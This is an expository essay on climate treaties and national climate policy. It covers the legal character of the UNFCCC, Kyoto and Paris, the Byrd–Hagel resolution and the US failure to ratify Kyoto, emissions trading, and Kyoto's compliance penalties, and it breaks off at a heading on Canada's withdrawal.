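# National climate policy and the missing binding climate treaty, from Byrd–Hagel to the Paris pledges

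## National climate laws, climate treaties and what makes a limit binding

Climate policy consists of the laws, taxes, subsidies and international agreements that governments use to try to limit global warming. It mainly targets emissions of greenhouse gases, which trap heat in the atmosphere, above all carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. Most of the rules that constrain power stations and car makers are national. Governments have also concluded three global climate treaties: the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. But no treaty sets enforceable emission limits for all major emitters.

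Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, ranked national climate measures by political difficulty. Publishing a climate plan is easiest, followed by setting up voluntary programmes or spending public money on research and subsidies. Regulating emissions is harder, and a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne emitted, is hardest. Regulation and taxes put large costs on particular firms, which then resist. But Harrison and Sundstrom expect these measures to work best because they give firms the strongest reason to change.

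### Free riding

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose ten similar countries can each make a cut that costs $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of damage, spread evenly over the ten. A country that acts alone pays $10 billion and gets $3 billion back. If all ten act, each pays $10 billion and gets $30 billion back, a net gain of $20 billion. But a country that does nothing while the other nine act gains $27 billion at no cost. Economists call it free riding when a country benefits from others' cuts without making its own.

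Competition adds to the problem. If one country makes its steel producers pay for their emissions, some production may move to places with weaker rules, along with its emissions, which is known as carbon leakage. Harrison and Sundstrom point out that an international agreement can ease both worries, because a government that would not act alone may act if it expects others to do the same. But governments are still tempted to free ride after an agreement, so the kind of promise the others have made matters a good deal.

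### Four properties of a limit

Specialists disagree about what counts as a binding promise. Slaughter (2015), a former president of the American Society of International Law, described the traditional treaty as a document with enforceable rules and sanctions, which national parliaments ratify. She wrote that the Paris Agreement fell well short of that standard, although she considered its looseness a strength. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, replied that she had merged several questions. A history of climate limits needs to distinguish four properties of an agreement: whether it is a treaty, whether it contains a legally binding emission target, whether it has an enforceable penalty, and whether it covers all major emitters.

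Whether a document is a treaty depends on what its parties intended. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal are good evidence of intent to make a treaty, because they would be pointless in a political declaration.

A treaty need not contain a legally binding target. Drafters mix duties with recommendations and statements of hope, and the verb usually determines which is which, with "shall" creating a duty and "should" only a recommendation. Duties also differ in what they require. *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020), by Jacob Werksman, a lead negotiator for the European Union in Paris, distinguishes obligations of result from obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a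 state to reach a given emission level. If the obligation is one of conduct, the state must take certain steps or make a certain effort, but it can miss the level without breaking the treaty.

Whether a rule is binding is separate from whether breaking it brings penalties. Most international agreements have little enforcement, while US law provides for trade sanctions against states that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not those states have broken any legal rule. If a rule can be binding without a court or a sanction, what does "binding" add? Bodansky admits that this is hard to answer without circular reasoning. He relies on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, for whom a rule is law when the officials who apply it regard compliance as required rather than optional.

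Coverage is independent of all this. A treaty with strict targets and real penalties could still leave out most of the world's emissions.

| | Treaty? | Legally binding emission target? | Enforceable penalty? | All major emitters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC (1992) | Yes | No, only an aim for industrialised countries | No | Yes, until the US exit takes effect in February 2027 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Yes | Yes, for the industrialised countries that joined | Weak | No, about a quarter of global emissions |
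| Paris Agreement (2015) | Yes | No, but states must set a pledge and report on it | No | Nearly all, but without the US since January 2026 |

There are three climate treaties, and one of them placed binding targets on some states. The missing treaty is one that would have a plain "yes" in every column.

Of the climate treaties, the UNFCCC came closest to universal membership, but its emissions target was the furthest from binding. Article 4.2 splits the target between two paragraphs (United Nations, 1992). One recognises that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the 1990s would help. The other requires industrialised countries to report on their policies and projected emissions, "with the aim of" returning to 1990 levels. The article firmly obliges these countries only to adopt policies and to report. US negotiators insisted on leaving the aim non-binding, according to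 Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

Kyoto's targets were obligations of result, meaning that countries had to meet them, and they were backed by a compliance system. But they applied only to industrialised countries, which set no new targets when the last period ended in 2020. In 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, confirmed that a state's failure to meet its Kyoto target may still be an internationally wrongful act, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

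Paris instead requires each state to prepare a national pledge, renew it every five years and report on its progress, but Bodansky finds no duty to achieve the pledge. The ICJ has since read the agreement more strictly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) summarises the judges' unanimous view that states do not have complete freedom over the content of their pledges and must use their best efforts to achieve them. The duty to use best efforts is still an obligation of conduct. The opinion is also advisory, so no state has to follow it.

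Even governments have had trouble with these distinctions. Shortly before the Paris conference, US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the agreement would "definitely not be a treaty", and President Hollande of France replied that there would be no accord unless it was legally binding. Bodansky (2015), in an earlier article also called *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, suggested that Kerry was using "treaty" in its narrower American sense, for agreements that the president sends to the Senate. Werksman blames the misunderstanding on a newspaper headline, since in the article itself Kerry had ruled out only binding reduction targets like Kyoto's. The two explanations are compatible, because the US government accepted a treaty in the international sense but wanted no new binding targets in it, so that the president could join without a Senate vote.

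The climate benefit of making a target binding is uncertain. An agreement's effect depends on how ambitious its commitments are, how many states take part and how far they comply. Werksman argues that binding agreements draw in parliaments, lead to national legislation and survive changes of government better. Bodansky accepts that a legal duty probably improves compliance, but warns that governments may respond by staying out or promising less. Empirical studies had not settled the matter when he wrote in 2016. Outside review can also put pressure on a state that misses a non-binding target, because other governments and voters at home will see the failure.

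### How states join and leave a treaty

A government usually joins a treaty by signing it, which signals support, and later ratifying it, which binds the state. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, with the same legal effect as ratifying. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The UNFCCC required fifty ratifications and took effect on 21 March 1994. It now has 198 parties, according to the secretariat's overview, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

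The United States signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 12 June 1992 and ratified it on 15 October 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the convention. In between, the Senate approved it by voice vote with no opposition. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty of this kind. Presidents enter most international agreements as "executive agreements" instead, usually with the approval of Congress but sometimes on their own authority, as President Obama did when he joined the Paris Agreement in 2016. International law does not distinguish between these routes.

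To leave the UNFCCC, a state need only give written notice to the UN Secretary-General once the treaty has been in force for it for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The Trump administration gave notice on 27 February 2026, so US membership will end on 27 February 2027, according to the UN's official notification, *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision notes that no other country has announced that it wants to leave. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had already taken effect on 27 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program ranks the US as the second-largest emitter today and the largest in history.

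Most US legal scholars think that a president may withdraw from such a treaty without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and declined to do so in 1979, when President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. A later president could rejoin the UNFCCC by depositing a new instrument of ratification or accession, which would take effect 90 days later. Contributors to Just Security argue that the Senate's 1992 consent would still suffice. In the ICJ's view, states outside the treaties, including those that have withdrawn, still have climate duties under human rights law and customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from the consistent practice of states.

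### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The UNFCCC gives its parties different duties. Every party must compile an inventory of its emissions and run a programme to limit them. Only the industrialised countries listed in the convention's first annex, the Annex I countries, have the further duties of Article 4.2, which aim to return emissions to 1990 levels. This division follows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share the problem and developed countries should take the lead. The convention's preamble justifies it on the grounds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per person in developing countries were still low and would have to grow as those countries grew richer.

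The principle has a strong moral basis, but if only rich countries limit their emissions, their industries compete with producers who face no limit. This problem grows as developing economies expand, and the UNFCCC has no mechanism that moves a country into Annex I when it becomes rich. Changing Annex I requires the approval of the country concerned. A country outside it can volunteer for the Article 4.2 duties, as Monaco did in 1992 and Kazakhstan in 2000, but China and India never have.

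In 1995 the parties agreed that Kyoto would bring no new limits for developing countries. Werksman writes that by the time of the Paris talks, the 1992 categories were outdated and had divided climate politics for decades. The Paris Agreement kept the principle of differentiated responsibilities but dropped the lists of countries, so each state now judges for itself what a fair contribution would be.

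### The two-level game

A government that negotiates a climate treaty needs agreement abroad and approval at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain over a text at the international level, and legislators and interest groups decide at the domestic level whether to accept it. *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) defines the central concept, the "win-set", as all the possible international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home. Countries can all ratify a treaty only if their win-sets overlap.

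Suppose two countries are bargaining over a common emission cut. A simple majority of the first country's legislature would accept any cut up to 5 per cent, and the second country will sign nothing weaker than 3 per cent, so they could agree on any figure from 3 to 5 per cent. If the first country's constitution instead requires a two-thirds majority, which is available only for cuts of 2 per cent or less, no cut is acceptable to both countries, even though no politician has changed their mind. The US Senate has such weight in climate diplomacy because it approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. If a treaty also requires new domestic legislation, opponents in the Senate can often force a vote that needs a majority of 60.

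A small win-set can also be an advantage. Negotiators who can credibly say that their legislature will accept nothing more may extract concessions from the other side. The risk is what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a government signs in good faith and then fails to win ratification. Foreign negotiators also cannot easily tell a real domestic constraint from a bluff. In the simplest version of the theory, negotiators anticipate the ratification votes and conclude only agreements that every legislature will ratify. Hovi and colleagues call Kyoto a deviant case because the United States shaped much of the protocol and signed it, but never ratified it.

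### How emissions trading works

Many of the disputes over national and global limits concern one instrument, emissions trading. A government sets a cap, which is a ceiling on total emissions, and issues allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne. Firms may buy and sell them. A small example with invented figures shows the effect:

- Two plants emit 100 tonnes each, and the government caps their total at 160 tonnes and gives each plant 80 allowances.
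- Plant A can cut a tonne for €10 and plant B for €50, so A cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare allowances to B for €30 each.
- Emissions fall to 160 tonnes at a cost of €400, whereas separate cuts of 20 tonnes at each plant would have cost €1,200.

Both plants gain from the trade. A earns €600 from its allowances, which more than covers its costs, and B pays €600 instead of €1,000. Trading affects who makes the cuts and how much they cost, but not total emissions, which the cap alone determines.

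An emissions trading scheme depends on an authority that can measure what each plant emits and punish any that emits more than its allowances permit. A national government has that power over firms on its territory. No authority has comparable power over national governments, so a global limit requires their agreement. National rules may make governments more willing to agree, by showing that cuts are affordable and by giving regulated firms a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. But national rules may also make a common limit seem unnecessary, or give a government something to offer in its place.

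## The Byrd–Hagel resolution and the US failure to ratify Kyoto

The United States helped write the Kyoto Protocol and signed it in November 1998, but never ratified it. The usual explanation is the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which the Senate passed 95–0 in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. Its main sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. But resistance to emission limits in Congress predated the resolution, and the senators who voted for it had different aims.

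### From the energy tax to the Berlin Mandate

Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 with Al Gore, who had worked on climate change in the Senate, as his vice president. On 21 April Clinton promised that the United States would return its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The administration planned to do this mainly through a tax on the heat content of fuels, called the BTU tax after the British thermal unit, which it presented as a way to reduce the budget deficit. Congress quickly killed the tax, although Clinton's party had a majority in both houses.

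An official who had worked on US climate policy in these years said that the defeat "changed everything", in an interview for *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie, 2013). Clinton kept the emissions goal, but a tax was now out of the question, which left emissions trading as the only market-based option. By 1997 senators expected the country to miss the goal by 10 to 13 per cent.

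In the spring of 1995 the parties to the UNFCCC met in Berlin and agreed that the convention's voluntary aims were inadequate. They adopted the Berlin Mandate, under which they would negotiate new limits on Annex I countries' emissions after 2000 and finish by 1997. Developing countries would take on no new commitments. Hovi and colleagues write that the US government accepted the mandate against the advice of several members of Congress. At a House hearing in March 1995, legislators had already asked for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters.

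Few people in the administration opposed a climate agreement at first. The White House, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency favoured one, and the Treasury paid little attention because nothing binding was under discussion. In July 1996 Timothy Wirth, the chief US negotiator, announced that the United States would support legally binding targets. The Treasury and the White House's economic advisers then demanded a say, as did the Senate, where many members felt that nobody had consulted them. The State Department proposed to discuss limits for developing countries only after Kyoto.

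### The two conditions

Byrd introduced the resolution on 12 June 1997. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) lists 46 senators from both parties as its sponsors, including Byrd himself. The final text, which the Senate adopted on 25 July, advised that the United States should not sign any climate agreement, at Kyoto or later, that had either of two defects:

- It would "mandate new commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for Annex I countries, unless it also imposed "new specific scheduled commitments" of the same kind on developing countries "within the same compliance period".
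- It "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

An agreement would fail the resolution's test if it either left out China and India or did serious economic harm. The Senate also asked the president to submit a detailed cost analysis and an explanation of any new laws needed with any treaty that required its consent.

The resolution gave no measure of "serious harm" and did not specify how large the developing countries' commitments had to be.

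Byrd–Hagel was a "sense of the Senate" resolution, which records an opinion and has no legal force. The president alone decides whether to sign a treaty, and Clinton later signed Kyoto despite the resolution. The Senate could also still have approved the protocol the next year. The resolution mattered as a forecast, since 34 senators are enough to block a treaty, and 46 had put their names to the resolution on the first day and about 65 by the day of the vote.

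### Why senators voted for it

The Senate debated the resolution for two hours, and five senators missed the vote. The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) prints the speeches, which show that the 95 senators who voted for the resolution had little in common.

Hagel told the Senate that the science was unclear and that it defied common sense to adopt a solution before anyone was certain there was a problem. He thought the draft treaty failed both of the resolution's conditions. Because it exempted about 130 countries, he argued, industries would move to places such as Mexico and global emissions would not fall. He also feared a UN body with the power to inspect and shut down American companies, and he opposed emissions trading in any form.

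Byrd accepted that human activity was probably warming the planet and wanted action "now". He objected to the Berlin Mandate, which he called a "fundamental blunder". He argued that China, India, Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia had to make binding commitments at Kyoto itself, but that these could be modest at first and should reflect each country's level of development. He was open to emissions trading. He said he did not want to kill the treaty, but if it came back without the developing countries he would "join in stabbing it in the heart".

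John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who later took part in the Paris talks as secretary of state, had declined to co-sponsor the resolution. He voted for it as a statement about negotiating tactics, saying it concerned how to reduce greenhouse gases, "not whether". He read the phrase about the same compliance period loosely, so that a developing country acting in good faith could take two, three, five or more years longer to reach its goal. Kerry told the Senate that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had intended it to be, and Kerry then qualified his remark.

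Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a co-sponsor, said he would oppose ratification whatever happened. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky argued for the same emission levels and timetables for every nation, but Byrd assured two colleagues that the resolution did not require identical commitments. Jon Kyl of Arizona complained that both readings were circulating. He pointed out that under Byrd's weaker reading, poor countries could accept the common timetable and still set themselves targets that cost them nothing.

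The White House's handling of the vote made the Senate look more united than it was. Downie's interviewees said that the White House had told Democrats they could vote yes because it preferred not to fight the resolution. Many of the interviewees came to see this as a big mistake. One recalled that the resolution acquired an "iconic status" far beyond that of an ordinary statement of opinion.

Byrd told the Senate in 1997 that the resolution would "add strength to our U.S. negotiating team", and in 2003 he again described it as "an effort to strengthen the hand of the administration". Patty Murray, a Democrat who wanted a treaty, thanked him for improving the American bargaining position. Byrd and Murray hoped to use the narrow range of treaties the Senate would accept to get concessions from other governments. Hagel, who thought the need for any treaty "questionable", had less reason to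 care whether the tactic worked.

### Industry, unions and the cost estimates

Hagel observed that the issue had united American business, labour and agriculture. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, estimated that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs, and its leaders argued that an agreement could not work unless it also bound developing countries. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers predicted that investment would move abroad. In November 1996, 18 farm and food organisations had asked Clinton to withdraw his support for binding limits until scientists agreed more firmly that they were justified. Of these groups, the unions probably had the most influence on Democrats. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, who generally supported international environmental agreements, gave jobs as her only reason for backing the resolution.

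The figures in the debate came mostly from opponents of the draft treaty and varied widely. An article that Hagel put into the record used a model by the consultancy Charles River Associates to predict the loss of 250,000 jobs. Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of losing up to 600,000 jobs a year. The administration had no estimate of its own. According to Hagel, Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had just told a House committee that the administration's long-awaited economic study had failed.

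In July 1998, after Kyoto, the council published an estimate that the United States could reach its target "at a relatively modest cost", provided it could use the protocol's trading mechanisms. Lawrence Summers, then deputy secretary of the Treasury, thought that cutting emissions was bound to be very expensive because almost every part of the economy produced them. Downie reports that the council's own economists shared some of these doubts.

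The same target could look cheap or ruinous depending on several assumptions, including how much emissions would grow without any policy. The US target at Kyoto was 7 per cent below 1990 levels, but Byrd put the necessary cut at more than 30 per cent below projected emissions. If emissions in 1990 were 100, the target was 93, and a cut of 30 per cent implies that emissions would otherwise have reached about 133.

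Where the cuts were made also mattered. International trading would let American firms pay for cheaper cuts in Russia or in developing countries. The council's optimism depended on this, and Byrd thought the target implausible without it. But governments had agreed only on the principle of trading and had not written the rules. Their talks in The Hague collapsed in November 2000 in a dispute between the United States and the European Union over the trading mechanisms.

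The low estimate also depended on how quickly emissions were cut. Frank Murkowski of Alaska cited work by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, which found that a gradual reduction would cost a fifth as much as the same reduction made quickly, since firms could wait for old equipment to wear out. Senators therefore had some reason to distrust the low estimate, which also assumed a trading system that did not yet exist and that Hagel, for one, did not want.

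### Kyoto, the signature and Bush's letter

On 22 October 1997 Clinton announced the US position for Kyoto, which was to return emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Summers and his superior, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, had argued against it. Hovi and colleagues recount that the US delegation held to this target at the conference until Gore arrived and told it "to show more flexibility". It then accepted the 7 per cent cut, though the European Union had wanted 15 per cent. The administration put the real cut at about 3 per cent, because the agreement used a later base year for three of the gases and gave credit for carbon that forests absorb.

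The United States obtained much of what it wanted, including emissions trading and credits for projects in developing countries. But China and the other developing countries refused to accept binding commitments. The resolution may have strengthened the American negotiators on other points, but it did not do so on developing-country commitments, which Byrd cared about most.

In January 1998 Byrd told the Senate that the protocol met neither of the resolution's conditions, although he admitted that its effect on the economy was not yet clear (Congressional Record, 1998). He said there was "virtually no chance" of a two-thirds majority. He praised the negotiators and called Kyoto a work in progress, but asked Clinton not to sign it yet because developing countries might take a signature as a sign that they could hold out.

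Republicans worried that the administration would carry out the protocol without a vote. Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the US team at Kyoto, assured a Senate committee in February that the administration would impose no binding restrictions on companies without the Senate's consent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998), Hagel and two other senior Republicans wrote to Clinton on 3 March asking him to confirm this personally. Republicans later added a clause to a spending bill for 1999 that barred federal spending on Kyoto-related initiatives.

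After the protocol had been negotiated, the administration tried to meet the Senate's first condition by pressing developing countries to accept limits voluntarily, an effort led by the State Department. At a UN climate conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998, President Menem of Argentina announced that his country would accept limits, and within 24 hours the United States signed the protocol. Kazakhstan made a similar promise. But China and India did not, and Clinton never submitted Kyoto to the Senate. Gore was by then preparing to run for president, and many of his advisers considered climate change a losing issue in the industrial states he needed to win.

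George W. Bush opposed Kyoto during the 2000 presidential campaign but promised a law to limit carbon dioxide emissions at home. In March 2001 he dropped the promise and confirmed his opposition to the protocol. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), dated 13 March, gives two reasons for rejecting it: it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and it would seriously harm the US economy. These matched the two conditions the Senate had set in the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997. Bush also cited the resolution's 95 to 0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective.

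The three senators' reactions suggest there was no such consensus. Kerry condemned the decision within weeks of the letter (Office of Senator Kerry, *Kerry Decries Bush Administration Abandonment of Critical Climate Change Treaty*, 2001). In May, Hagel said that Bush had "merely stated the obvious" (Congressional Record, 2001). In August, Byrd told the Senate that he had urged Bush not to abandon the negotiations and was disappointed that 178 countries had reached an agreement on Kyoto's rules while the United States stood aside (Congressional Record, *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response*, 2001).

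### Why negotiators agreed to a treaty the Senate would reject

The Senate's position was public before the Kyoto conference began, yet the delegations concluded an agreement that plainly violated it. Hovi and colleagues put three possible explanations to 26 participants and observers: nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans. They held most of the interviews in 2008, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They asked an open question about why the United States had stayed out before reading their own explanations aloud.

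Foreign delegations may have thought the Senate was bluffing, and many interviewees found this at least partly plausible. A German said most delegations overestimated the president's power and believed he could override the Senate. Another recalled the general reaction as "just another resolution", of the kind that parliaments pass and governments ignore. A Norwegian said the Europeans had suspected the Americans of "hiding behind the Senate". Some officials in Washington may also have misjudged the Senate, as they apparently hoped that side agreements with large developing countries would win senators over. But several interviewees insisted that nearly every delegation knew of the resolution and understood that ratification would be difficult. An American added that relations between Congress and the White House were too bad for them to have coordinated a bluff.

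Interviewees gave much less support to the researchers' second suggestion, that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Some Germans confirmed they could not have gone home with a weak agreement, but most interviewees remembered American participation as essential. The Europeans had made large concessions to secure it, and many people doubted the protocol could survive without it. Two interviewees said the argument about long-term benefits became popular only after Bush's decision, as a way to make the best of it.

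The explanation with the most support, and also the most disputed, was that Clinton and Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make them look climate-friendly. Its supporters pointed to Gore's intervention in Kyoto, which convinced European delegations that they could get a deal on their own terms. They also noted that the administration had no plan for winning over senators and held fewer public events on climate change after Kyoto than before. Critics called this explanation cynical, replying that both men cared about the problem and that the administration was still trying in The Hague in 2000 to get a version the Senate could ratify. Hovi and colleagues also object that if the aim was to blame the Republicans, the best course was to send them the treaty and let them reject it.

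A milder version of this explanation fits the events better. The American interviewees who favoured it mostly meant that Clinton wanted to take a stand on the climate, and fewer thought he expected no downside. The approach to Argentina suggests that the administration had not quite given up on the Senate when it signed. But it had accepted a target at Kyoto without knowing how it would get the votes.

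The interviews have clear limits. They took place about ten years after the events. At least five of the nine Americans had worked in Clinton's White House or State Department and were in effect judging their own side's motives, while the Germans and Norwegians were judging them as outsiders. The researchers found some interviewees through recommendations from others. Their list includes no senators and only two former Senate staff members.

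They also interviewed nobody from a developing country, for lack of time and money. This is a serious gap, because the Senate's first condition depended on those countries. In his 1998 speech, Byrd gives their case only at second hand. Chinese or Indian negotiators might have been able to say whether any offer would have changed their answer. Without their accounts, it is hard to know whether US diplomats could ever have met the Senate's condition.

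### Whether the resolution killed ratification

The case for blaming the resolution rests on its effects after the vote. According to Downie, it immediately affected the US negotiating position, because the White House now had to reconcile it with the Berlin Mandate. It also put 95 senators on record. Even if all five absentees had supported Kyoto, ratification would have required 62 of those 95 to vote for a treaty that broke the terms they had endorsed. Bush later cited the 95–0 vote in opposing Kyoto.

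Most of the opposition predated the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Congress had rejected the energy tax in 1993, House members had objected to a treaty without developing countries in March 1995, and the farm organisations had written to Clinton in November 1996. The 46 senators who sponsored the resolution in June 1997 were reacting to a decision governments had made in Berlin two years earlier. The protocol would have come before the same Senate even without the resolution. One American interviewed by Hovi and colleagues thought the administration might have moved a few senators, "but not enough to get the necessary majority".

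Nobody can be sure whether the Senate would have ratified Kyoto, because it never voted on the treaty. The 1997 vote on the Byrd–Hagel resolution is a poor substitute, since it put Kerry, who supported a climate treaty, on the same side as Inhofe, who opposed one. The vote probably overstated opposition to any climate treaty, but opposition to Kyoto was very likely well above the 34 votes needed to block it. The resolution made that opposition public, and the opposition looked unanimous because the White House decided not to contest the resolution.

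Even with the Senate's consent, Congress would have had to pass laws to meet the target. Senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states generally opposed putting a price on carbon, as Congress had shown when it rejected the energy tax.

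## The Kyoto Protocol in force: binding targets, weak penalties and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. It is the only climate treaty with legally binding emission limits, so it is the closest thing to a test of what such limits achieve.

### Assigned amounts and trading

Thirty-eight industrialised and former communist countries negotiated targets, listed in the protocol's Annex B. Together, the targets would have brought these countries' average emissions in 2008–2012 to 5 per cent below the 1990 level, according to Environment Canada. The European Union promised a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent, and Canada and Japan 6 per cent. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay within their 1990 level. Norway could emit 1 per cent more than in 1990, Australia 8 per cent and Iceland 10 per cent.

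Each country's percentage target translated into a quantity of emissions for the five years, called its "assigned amount". Canada emitted about 594 million tonnes in 1990, so a 6 per cent cut left it 558 million tonnes a year, or 2,792 million tonnes for the period. It received this quantity as assigned amount units of one tonne each, which were in effect allowances for governments. By the end of the process, a country had to hold enough units to cover its emissions for the period.

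A country that was short of units could get more in several ways:

- It could buy spare units from another country with a target.
- Through "joint implementation", it could pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target and receive credits for the reduction.
- Through the clean development mechanism, it could buy credits from projects in developing countries, which had no targets.
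- It could claim credits for carbon that its own forests and farmland absorbed.

Credits from developing countries were the riskiest for the climate. The host country had no cap, so if a wind farm would have been built anyway, its credits allowed a rich country to emit more.

The forest credits weakened the targets before the protocol took effect. McLean and Stone (2012), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, cite an estimate that the targets agreed in 1997 averaged 96.6 per cent of 1990 emissions. After governments settled the detailed rules at Marrakesh in 2001, the effective figure rose to 101 per cent.

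### How Russia brought the protocol into force

Kyoto could take effect only once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including Annex I countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland's ratification on 23 May 2002 met the first condition. But President Bush had rejected the protocol in 2001, and without the United States, the second condition could be met only if Russia, which accounted for 17.4 per cent of the group's emissions, joined.

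Russia had to do very little under the treaty. Its emissions had fallen by 28 per cent during the economic collapse of the 1990s, so a target at the 1990 level gave it a large surplus to sell. At Marrakesh it almost doubled its credit for forest management, which raised its effective limit to 105 per cent of 1990 emissions. Even so, it delayed ratification. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told President Putin that the treaty lacked a scientific foundation, and Putin's economic adviser Andrei Illarionov compared it to fascism.

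McLean and Stone doubt that this opposition constrained Putin, because his party controlled parliament. In their account, he was waiting for the European Union to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had insisted that Russia first raise its domestic gas prices to world levels. It then offered to ease Russia's WTO application in return for ratification, and the lower house of parliament approved Kyoto by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October 2004. Higher gas prices would have cut Russian emissions far more than Kyoto did.

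### European incentives and the two-level account

Russia's bargaining looks like a case of Putnam's two-level game. McLean and Stone tested whether Kyoto as a whole followed that pattern. If it did, countries where ratification was difficult should have received looser targets, and countries with looser targets should have ratified sooner.

The study measured the looseness of each target as the gap between the country's limit and its projected carbon dioxide emissions in 2010. One statistical model tested whether this gap, domestic politics and ties to the EU affected how quickly each country ratified between 1997 and 2003. A second tested whether the expected difficulty of ratification affected the targets themselves. Neither model showed a significant effect.

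A country's relationship with the EU was a much better predictor. Among countries with targets, the chance of ratifying at any given moment in the model was about 36 times higher for EU members than for comparable outsiders, and more than 20 times higher for countries applying to join. The exact multiples are unreliable, since they come from about 35 countries, but the pattern is simple to explain. EU members ratified together soon after Marrakesh, and applicants had to join every environmental treaty to which the EU was a party. When Poland was preparing to ratify in 2002, its environment minister spoke of "essential political benefits" for its integration into Europe.

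McLean and Stone also report that applicants accepted much tighter targets than other countries, after adjusting for the generous treatment of former communist states. This finding is weaker because the only former communist countries with targets that were not applicants in their data were Russia, Ukraine and Croatia. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how lenient Russia's and Ukraine's targets were.

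McLean and Stone overstate their results when they say these put "a final nail into the coffin" of the two-level explanation of Kyoto. A sample this small can easily miss a real effect, and their data on ratification stop before Russia ratified. They also found that domestic politics affected when countries ratified. Countries with parliamentary systems ratified sooner, and those with right-wing governments later. They accept that domestic politics was decisive in the United States, which they consider too powerful for European diplomacy to move.

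The two-level account therefore explains the American refusal better than it explains why others joined. Many governments ratified because the EU could offer them something that outweighed their fears about the treaty, but it had no comparable offer for the United States.

### The penalty, step by step

The parties adopted Kyoto's compliance rules in December 2005, in a decision published by the UNFCCC secretariat. The rules set up a Compliance Committee with two branches, one to advise countries in difficulty and one to enforce the targets. Suppose that a country's limit for 2008–2012 is 500 million tonnes and it emits 510 million:

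1. Expert reviewers check its emissions for the last year of the period. The country then has 100 days to buy units for the missing 10 million tonnes, in which case it has complied.
2. If it does not buy them, the reviewers or another country can bring the case to the committee. The country may submit a written defence and ask for a hearing before the enforcement branch.
3. The branch declares the country in breach and deducts 13 million tonnes, 1.3 times the excess, from its allocation for the next period. If that allocation was 480 million tonnes, 467 million remain.
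4. The country loses the right to sell units. Within three months it must also submit a plan for meeting its next target.

The country can appeal to the meeting of all the parties, but only on the ground that the branch denied it due process, and overturning the decision takes a three-quarters majority. Climate Action Network, an alliance of environmental groups, called the right of appeal a major concession to China and other developing countries, which did not want the branch to be fully independent of governments.

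The procedure is fairly strict by the standards of international law, but the penalty works like a loan. If a country emits 10 million tonnes too much, 13 million are deducted from its later allowance, which over five years is equivalent to interest of about 5 per cent a year. The rules include no fines or trade sanctions. Losing the right to sell units is also a mild punishment for a country that has too few of them.

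A country can easily avoid the deduction from its next allocation. Governments negotiate their own targets for the next period, so a country that expects to lose 13 million tonnes can hold out for a limit that is 13 million tonnes higher. If the parties don't agree on another period, there is no allocation to reduce. A country can also leave the protocol with a year's notice.

Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but even the deduction for missing them had an uncertain legal status. Under Article 18, the parties could adopt a compliance procedure with "binding consequences" only by amending the protocol. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so a government that expected to miss its target could have avoided the penalty by not ratifying. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment in 2005, but the parties adopted the compliance rules by ordinary decision, which avoided another round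 of ratification.

### Canada's withdrawal

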